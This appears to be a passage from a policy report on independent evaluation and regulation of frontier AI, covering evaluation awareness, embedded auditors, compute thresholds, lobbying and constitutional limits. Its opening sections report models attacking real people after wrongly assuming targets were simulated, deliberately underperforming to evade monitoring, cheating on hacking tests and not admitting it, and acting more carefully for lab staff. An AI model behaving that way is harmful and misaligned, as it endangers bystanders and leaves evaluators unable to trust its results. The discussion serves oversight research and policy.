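A model that suspects a situation isn't real can also be more dangerous. In one of AISI's own hacking tests in 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend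 that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. This seems right, since a model that makes the same mistake after release will do real harm.

Tests of ability can also mislead evaluators. A model may deliberately do badly, as OpenAI found Astra could when instructed to evade monitoring, or it may cheat and look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. AISI reads transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating its published results, but this takes time, and it worries that faster releases will leave evaluators too little.

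One remedy is to measure whether a model recognises a test without relying on what it says. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a Llama model, and the classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones. Outsiders can't use such methods on a closed model without access to its internals, and Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, argues for giving evaluators deeper access. Evaluators with that access can detect that a model distinguishes tests from real use, but they still have to find out whether it behaves differently in the two cases.

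Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, but this can be dangerous. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers would have it, and this let the agents reach real people. Evaluators can avoid artificial tests by sampling the model's ordinary work, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, told Krywko that this does not let them anticipate new problems. Transluce also found that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, although the effects were small on average. Models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously, so an embedded evaluator with a staff account might see a slightly more careful model than the public does.

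### Models the public never sees

Outside evaluators used to test mainly a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. But the main facts support it, since OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the attack.

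Companies can let outsiders examine models the public has not seen. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But the assessment covered only four weeks and ended two months before OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for longer assessments with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice. They will examine training data, unreleased models and records of suspicious behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour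 in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but restricts the kind of evidence Chiodo thinks auditors need most. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz is glad that the assessments are happening but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

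A law could also require companies to release a model publicly for some months before using it for their own research. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that this would uncover the relevant dangers, because the public lacks access to the company's research tools and training systems. Lorica prefers requiring companies to evaluate a model before using it to develop its successor, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had met them. Outside evaluators could do some of this work if there were enough of them.

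### Who is qualified to look?

Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them work for the companies that build the models. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, as saying that "the AI universe is a very small one".

The shortage matters more as laws become more demanding. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring audits of whether companies keep their own promises. A bill in Massachusetts would add an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. If each evaluation took six people four months, as Apollo's project at OpenAI did, each company would keep a team of six permanently busy, and ten companies would need 60 people. Broader evaluations would need more, because Apollo covers only one of several subjects at OpenAI. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert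 for every role on the development team, which would require far more people. That standard is probably too strict, since financial auditors check samples of a company's work without repeating all of it.

Legislators can phase in such duties. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin they were working on a federal bill that would use private auditors, and Jacobs said the government would do some of the auditing until there were enough private auditors. This would give the profession time to grow, but government agencies need the same experts.

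Agencies struggle to hire those experts. Federal rules cap most civil servants' salaries at a little under $200,000 a year, and AI companies can pay experienced researchers several times as much. States have smaller budgets. People also leave policy work for the companies. An adviser to Ziosi and colleagues, for example, has since joined OpenAI. Governments can raise pay for specialists or borrow staff from companies and universities, though borrowed staff may be lenient with an employer they expect to return to. AISI's work shows that a government can build expertise, but it took years, and Britain still has no law that uses it.

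Evaluators also have to be independent. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

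The comparison with banks fails mainly because AI evaluators lack bank supervisors' authority. A bank can't make its supervisors leave, except under a voluntary scheme like the one the SEC ran before 2008. A law could give METR's staff the same security without otherwise changing their work. Social ties are harder to deal with, because the people who understand frontier models best have often worked with the people who build them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry or the movement would greatly shrink an already small profession.

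The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit them and assign them to companies, with industry fees covering the cost. Companies could then no longer pick lenient auditors, but while only a few organisations are qualified, the body would have few to choose from. Accreditation also depends on good standards, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than people.

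### Secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how the company trains its models, are commercially sensitive. Companies usually handle this by showing the evidence to evaluators and letting them publish their conclusions, as in METR's reviews of Anthropic.

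The public then has to trust the evaluator, and the company can still decide what to remove. Amodei promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose, which goes too far because nobody should publish a working method for getting past a model's biological safeguards. Edwards objects more convincingly that decisions about redactions will be political and commercial rather than technical.

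For its October study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether the study's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see where they were relying on its word, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. A government could go further by having a court or a security-cleared agency decide disputes over redactions. This would take the decision away from the company but could delay publication.

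Outside testing can itself cause accidents. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which told Claude it had no internet access when a configuration mistake had given it access. After its own accident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and could resume most of its work around the start of October. During the pause, Britain lost some of its ability to check new models. Smaller auditors may struggle to afford similar precautions. Every extra person with access to unreleased models also gives spies another target, which is a reason to let evaluators work on the company's own secure systems, as METR's team does at Anthropic.

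### Why compute thresholds go out of date

Before anyone inspects a model, the law has to define which models it covers. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) of training computation, and the EU sets its at 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just above the EU threshold and about an eighth of California's.

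Developers learn to get the same performance with less computation, so a fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering the abilities it was meant to catch. If a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today and the amount falls to a third every year, it will take about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year from now.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
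| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

At this rate, lowering the threshold tenfold would keep models with this ability covered for about two more years. It would also cover more models that are not especially dangerous, and their number would grow as large training runs become common. A legislature would have to keep raising the threshold to cover only the most capable models, but keep lowering it to cover a particular danger.

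Training is also only part of what makes a model capable. A developer can let a finished model spend longer on a problem, or have it try many times and choose the best answer. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability which would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation when it answers. The numbers are illustrative, but such a model would fall below both thresholds. Developers can also stay below a threshold by building on existing models or reusing parts of them.

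Ansari concludes that training computation is still useful for a first screening. A threshold spares most small developers any paperwork. Legislators can combine it with other criteria, such as research spending, which AB 1 would use. They can also let a regulator designate smaller models, as the European Commission can. But spending is a poor indicator of what a particular model can do, and a regulator that designates models by ability needs reliable tests and people who can interpret them.

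Governments could also oversee how people use models after training, for instance by requiring the companies that run them to check customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity. Ansari examined twenty methods of monitoring, checking or restricting models in use and found that major providers already had the basic technology for fifteen. None of the methods was adequate against a company that had a state's resources and wanted to evade them. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run does.

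## What political and legal forces stand against mandatory oversight?

Once a legislature has decided what to check, it still has to pass a law and defend it in court. AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to influence which laws pass, and so have groups that want stricter rules. Opponents also make arguments that deserve an answer regardless of who funds them. The US Constitution also limits what a state can require.

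### Election money on both sides

Much of the election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to the news outlet NOTUS. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of the biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

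In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) calculated from federal filings that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by election day, 3 November. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations by AI developers, executives and investors at more than $180 million, counting nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. That total includes Anthropic's money, so not all of it went to fighting regulation. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million.

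The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. One exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency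 super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But most of the two industries' money came from crypto, so these losses are weak evidence about AI spending alone.

Such spending can also influence legislation without winning elections. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent on defeating Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, though nobody can count how often this happens. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) describes more open pressure from Innovation Council Action, a group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, which planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose.

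Lobbying has grown too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter. One campaigner told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The election figures contradict this, and companies don't have to reveal in federal lobbying disclosures which side of a bill they took.

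### What happened to the New York and California bills

The RAISE Act is the best-documented case of pressure on a particular bill. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores says he wrote the act because companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 White House pledges. He sent early drafts to the AI companies the bill would affect, and some gave detailed comments. Others, particularly Californian venture capital groups, gave none and later paid to fight the bill.

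One opponent, the American Innovators Network, is backed by Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. It signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times. The bill covered only developers that had spent over $100 million on computation for training, but some of the group's ads called it bad for start-ups.

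In December 2025 Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Dayen, an editor at The American Prospect, notes that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade association Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. The bill's supporters had also held one, which raised nearly $250,000, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

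It is hard to say how much the money mattered. State senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's other author, said he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations. But Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that Hochul's changes went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the association preferred some of the original wording. Hochul may also have sincerely wanted a common standard with California, as she said. City & State (2025) reports that legislators got her to restore some provisions before she signed.

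An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made companies report any theft of a model's weights. The final text requires this only if the theft causes death or injury, by which time the thief has the model and may have used it. Gounardes had deliberately avoided this gap in New York, but then had to accept California's wording. The San Francisco Public Press attributes the change to SB 53 to industry lobbying, but the legislature would not release the correspondence that might show who asked for it.

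### Would rules favour the largest companies?

A common economic objection to regulation is that it hurts small companies most, because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose compliance takes 50 people who cost $400,000 each, or $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but about 0.03% for one with $65 billion.

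The best-known cost estimates concern the EU's rules for high-risk systems, and they vary by source. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost roughly €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 to verify compliance. The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, forecast that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The forecast relied partly on a study done for the Commission, but researchers behind that study objected that the Center had treated a worst case, in which a company was doing none of the required work already, as typical.

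We can learn little from either estimate about frontier developers, which already do much of what SB 53 requires. The revenue thresholds in California's and New York's laws also exempt small companies from the main duties, but they exempt well-funded start-ups with no sales too. Legislators can't fully protect small companies from compliance costs and also cover every developer of dangerous models.

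Regulatory capture is a related worry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that suited it. A licence that only a few rich companies could obtain would fit Stigler's theory well, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit it poorly because they require no licence and spare small companies most of the work.

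Capture can also produce a regulator that requires too little of everyone, which is closer to what happened to the two state bills. People move easily between regulators and the companies they supervise, and this is hard to avoid because there are few experts. Supporters of regulation can fairly reply that under self-regulation the companies control the rules from the start. But a captured regulator could be worse than none if its approval reassured the public or persuaded a court that a careless company had been careful enough. Waiting periods before officials can join a company they supervised would help, but would also make regulatory jobs harder to fill.

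### Would developers fall behind China or move away?

The fear of losing ground to China is a stronger argument against limits on research, like those in California's SB 27, than against reporting duties, which take developers little time. Making developers wait 60 days before using each new model to help build its successor would delay superintelligence by an estimated four months. If the American lead were six months, that delay might use up most of it.

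Some rules could protect the US lead over China. A country that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it, so a law requiring better security for weights might help the United States even if it slowed American companies a little. Being first is also less of an advantage if the developer can't control what it has built. Neither point does much to defend a cap on research, so supporters of a cap have to hope for an agreement with China or argue that the extra safety is worth a smaller lead.

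Companies have also warned that regulation would drive them out of a state. In August 2024 OpenAI told Scott Wiener that SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that it would apply to any company doing business there, wherever its headquarters were. His reply is a good one as long as the company wants Californian customers, but it is less convincing for SB 27, because a company might do its research in another state and still sell the finished model in California. Moving would still mean persuading hundreds of sought-after researchers to leave the Bay Area.

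A more realistic danger is that companies withhold products from a strict market. In July 2024, Meta said it would not give the EU its next model that could handle both images and text, because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. Its main concern was European privacy law, not the AI Act, but the decision shows that users can lose access even if no company relocates.

### Could officials use the power for political ends?

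The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic lends weight to Stavros Gadinis's warning about a federal regulator whom the president can fire. In early 2026 the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. An appeals court in Washington then refused to suspend a parallel designation while that case continued.

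The Defense Department did this without an AI regulator, but a new regulator with power to stop a model would give officials another way to punish a company they disliked. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the risk but slow action in an emergency. A law could make emergency orders expire after a few days unless a judge extended them.

State officials have political motives too. Californians elect their attorney general, who may gain votes by suing an unpopular company or raise campaign money by not acting against one that donates.

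### Can a state make a company describe its risks?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a state can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable. A law that makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject usually has to pass a much stricter test.

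California has lost two relevant cases in the federal appeals court for the western states. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. Although businesses would have given these assessments to the state on request without publishing them, the court found in August 2024 that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies judge how harmful other people's speech was. The next month, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled similarly on a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

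SB 53 also makes companies assess and describe a risk, and an opponent could argue that any estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is a controversial opinion. California could answer that its law is about weapons and cyberattacks, not lawful speech, and that the leading companies published such assessments before the law required them. The state seems to have the better argument, but *NetChoice* makes the result uncertain.

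xAI has challenged a related Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. A description of data is closer to plain fact than a forecast of catastrophe is, so the decision helps incident reports more than it helps safety frameworks.

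Rules about what a company does, such as monitoring its tests, are safer from free-speech challenges than rules about what it says. Embedded evaluators also raise a Fourth Amendment issue, because the amendment limits searches of businesses. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to contest an inspection beforehand. Courts make exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining. California would be more likely to win a legal challenge if companies could take disputes about access to a judge.

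### Can one state regulate a national industry?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that Trump's December 2025 executive order suggests several ways to attack laws like the RAISE Act, including on interstate commerce grounds.

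This argument became weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers there had to change their methods or give up a large market. The court upheld the law and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it has large effects outside the state. A challenger can still win by proving that a law favours local businesses, or sometimes that its burden clearly exceeds its local benefits.

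A model that a company sells in California is in roughly the same position as the pork in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, where the Supreme Court let California set rules for pork sold in the state even if it was produced elsewhere. California's case would be weaker if a company trained a model in Texas and used it only there. Many of the newer proposals, including SB 27, concern research and internal use, and the state might have little power over the research of a developer whose staff and computers are elsewhere.

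### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

A company that hires its own auditor can replace a strict one with a more lenient one. Lorica gives the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many shaky mortgage-backed securities.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In results published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements.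 In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed assignment, payment and rechecking together, so it can't show which mattered most. Rechecking an AI evaluation would be much harder than having a second engineer measure the same chimney, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

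| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | What threatens independence? |
|---|---|---|
| The company hires the auditor, as under the White House accord | The company | The auditor wants the next contract |
| The state assigns the auditor, as AB 1 proposes for embedded evaluators | A public official | Political pressure, or a wish to please the official who gives out the work |
| A levy on the industry pays for audits, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes | Whoever the law names, such as an accrediting body | The industry can bargain over the size and terms of the levy |

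If the state assigns the auditor but the company negotiates the fee, the company keeps some influence over the auditor. A levy that the company must pay whatever the auditor finds removes that influence. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would combine assigned auditors with such a levy.

Funding a regulator through levies can give the companies it regulates leverage over it. Fees from drug companies pay for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines. Congress has to renew these fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated the terms with the industry. Critics think this makes the agency too eager to meet the companies' deadlines. AI companies would have less leverage if the legislature set a permanent levy without such a negotiation.

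An audit can be sound even when the company being audited pays for it. Lorica prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that has tested products for safety since the 1890s. Manufacturers pay it to test their products, but insurers, who would pay for any fires, helped to found it and relied on its findings. AI has few insurers with that much at stake, and Lorica doubts that they could price the risks with so little historical data.

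An independent auditor also needs access. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five proposals for governing AI. One, from the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups, would give independent auditors full access to companies' data and interfaces and make their audits public. Publishing audits also supports independence, because other experts can check whether an auditor's conclusion follows from the evidence.

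### Why do some companies ask for regulation?

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Eight days later he said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within two days. A company can consistently support some rules and oppose others, but it is reasonable to ask which rules it supports and what complying with them would cost.

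Companies may sincerely want a law that binds their rivals too, because competition keeps them from being as careful as they would like. Anthropic has the best claim to this motive. It was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it spent $200,000 lobbying over the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the super PAC network. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, quotes Anthropic as saying that the group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". A company that mainly wanted cheap, uniform rules would have had good reason to support such a freeze. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, though Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million.

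Some evidence also suggests that self-interest explains Anthropic's support for regulation. SB 53 mostly required Anthropic to do what it already did, while rivals with thinner frameworks had to change more. Its support also helps its reputation with recruits and customers. In 2024, when California was considering the tougher SB 1047, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to limit penalties before any harm had occurred, and they largely agreed. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules, which may have been true, but the changes also left companies with more control.

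OpenAI's record is more mixed. It opposed SB 1047, and in August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice or certain federal agreements as complying with California's rules. In June 2026 it proposed a federal law that would override state laws. This would spare it from following several similar sets of rules, which is a legitimate aim, but would also protect it from stricter ones. Brockman has also given millions to Leading the Future. Although the money was his own, the donations make OpenAI's requests for regulation harder to take at face value.

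These motives can exist together, and a good rule is no worse because a company profits from it. But a company's support for a rule is better evidence of its motives when the rule would impose a burden on it that its rivals would avoid. SB 27 would impose such a burden on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so their lobbying on that bill in 2027 should be better evidence of their motives than Anthropic's support for SB 53 was.
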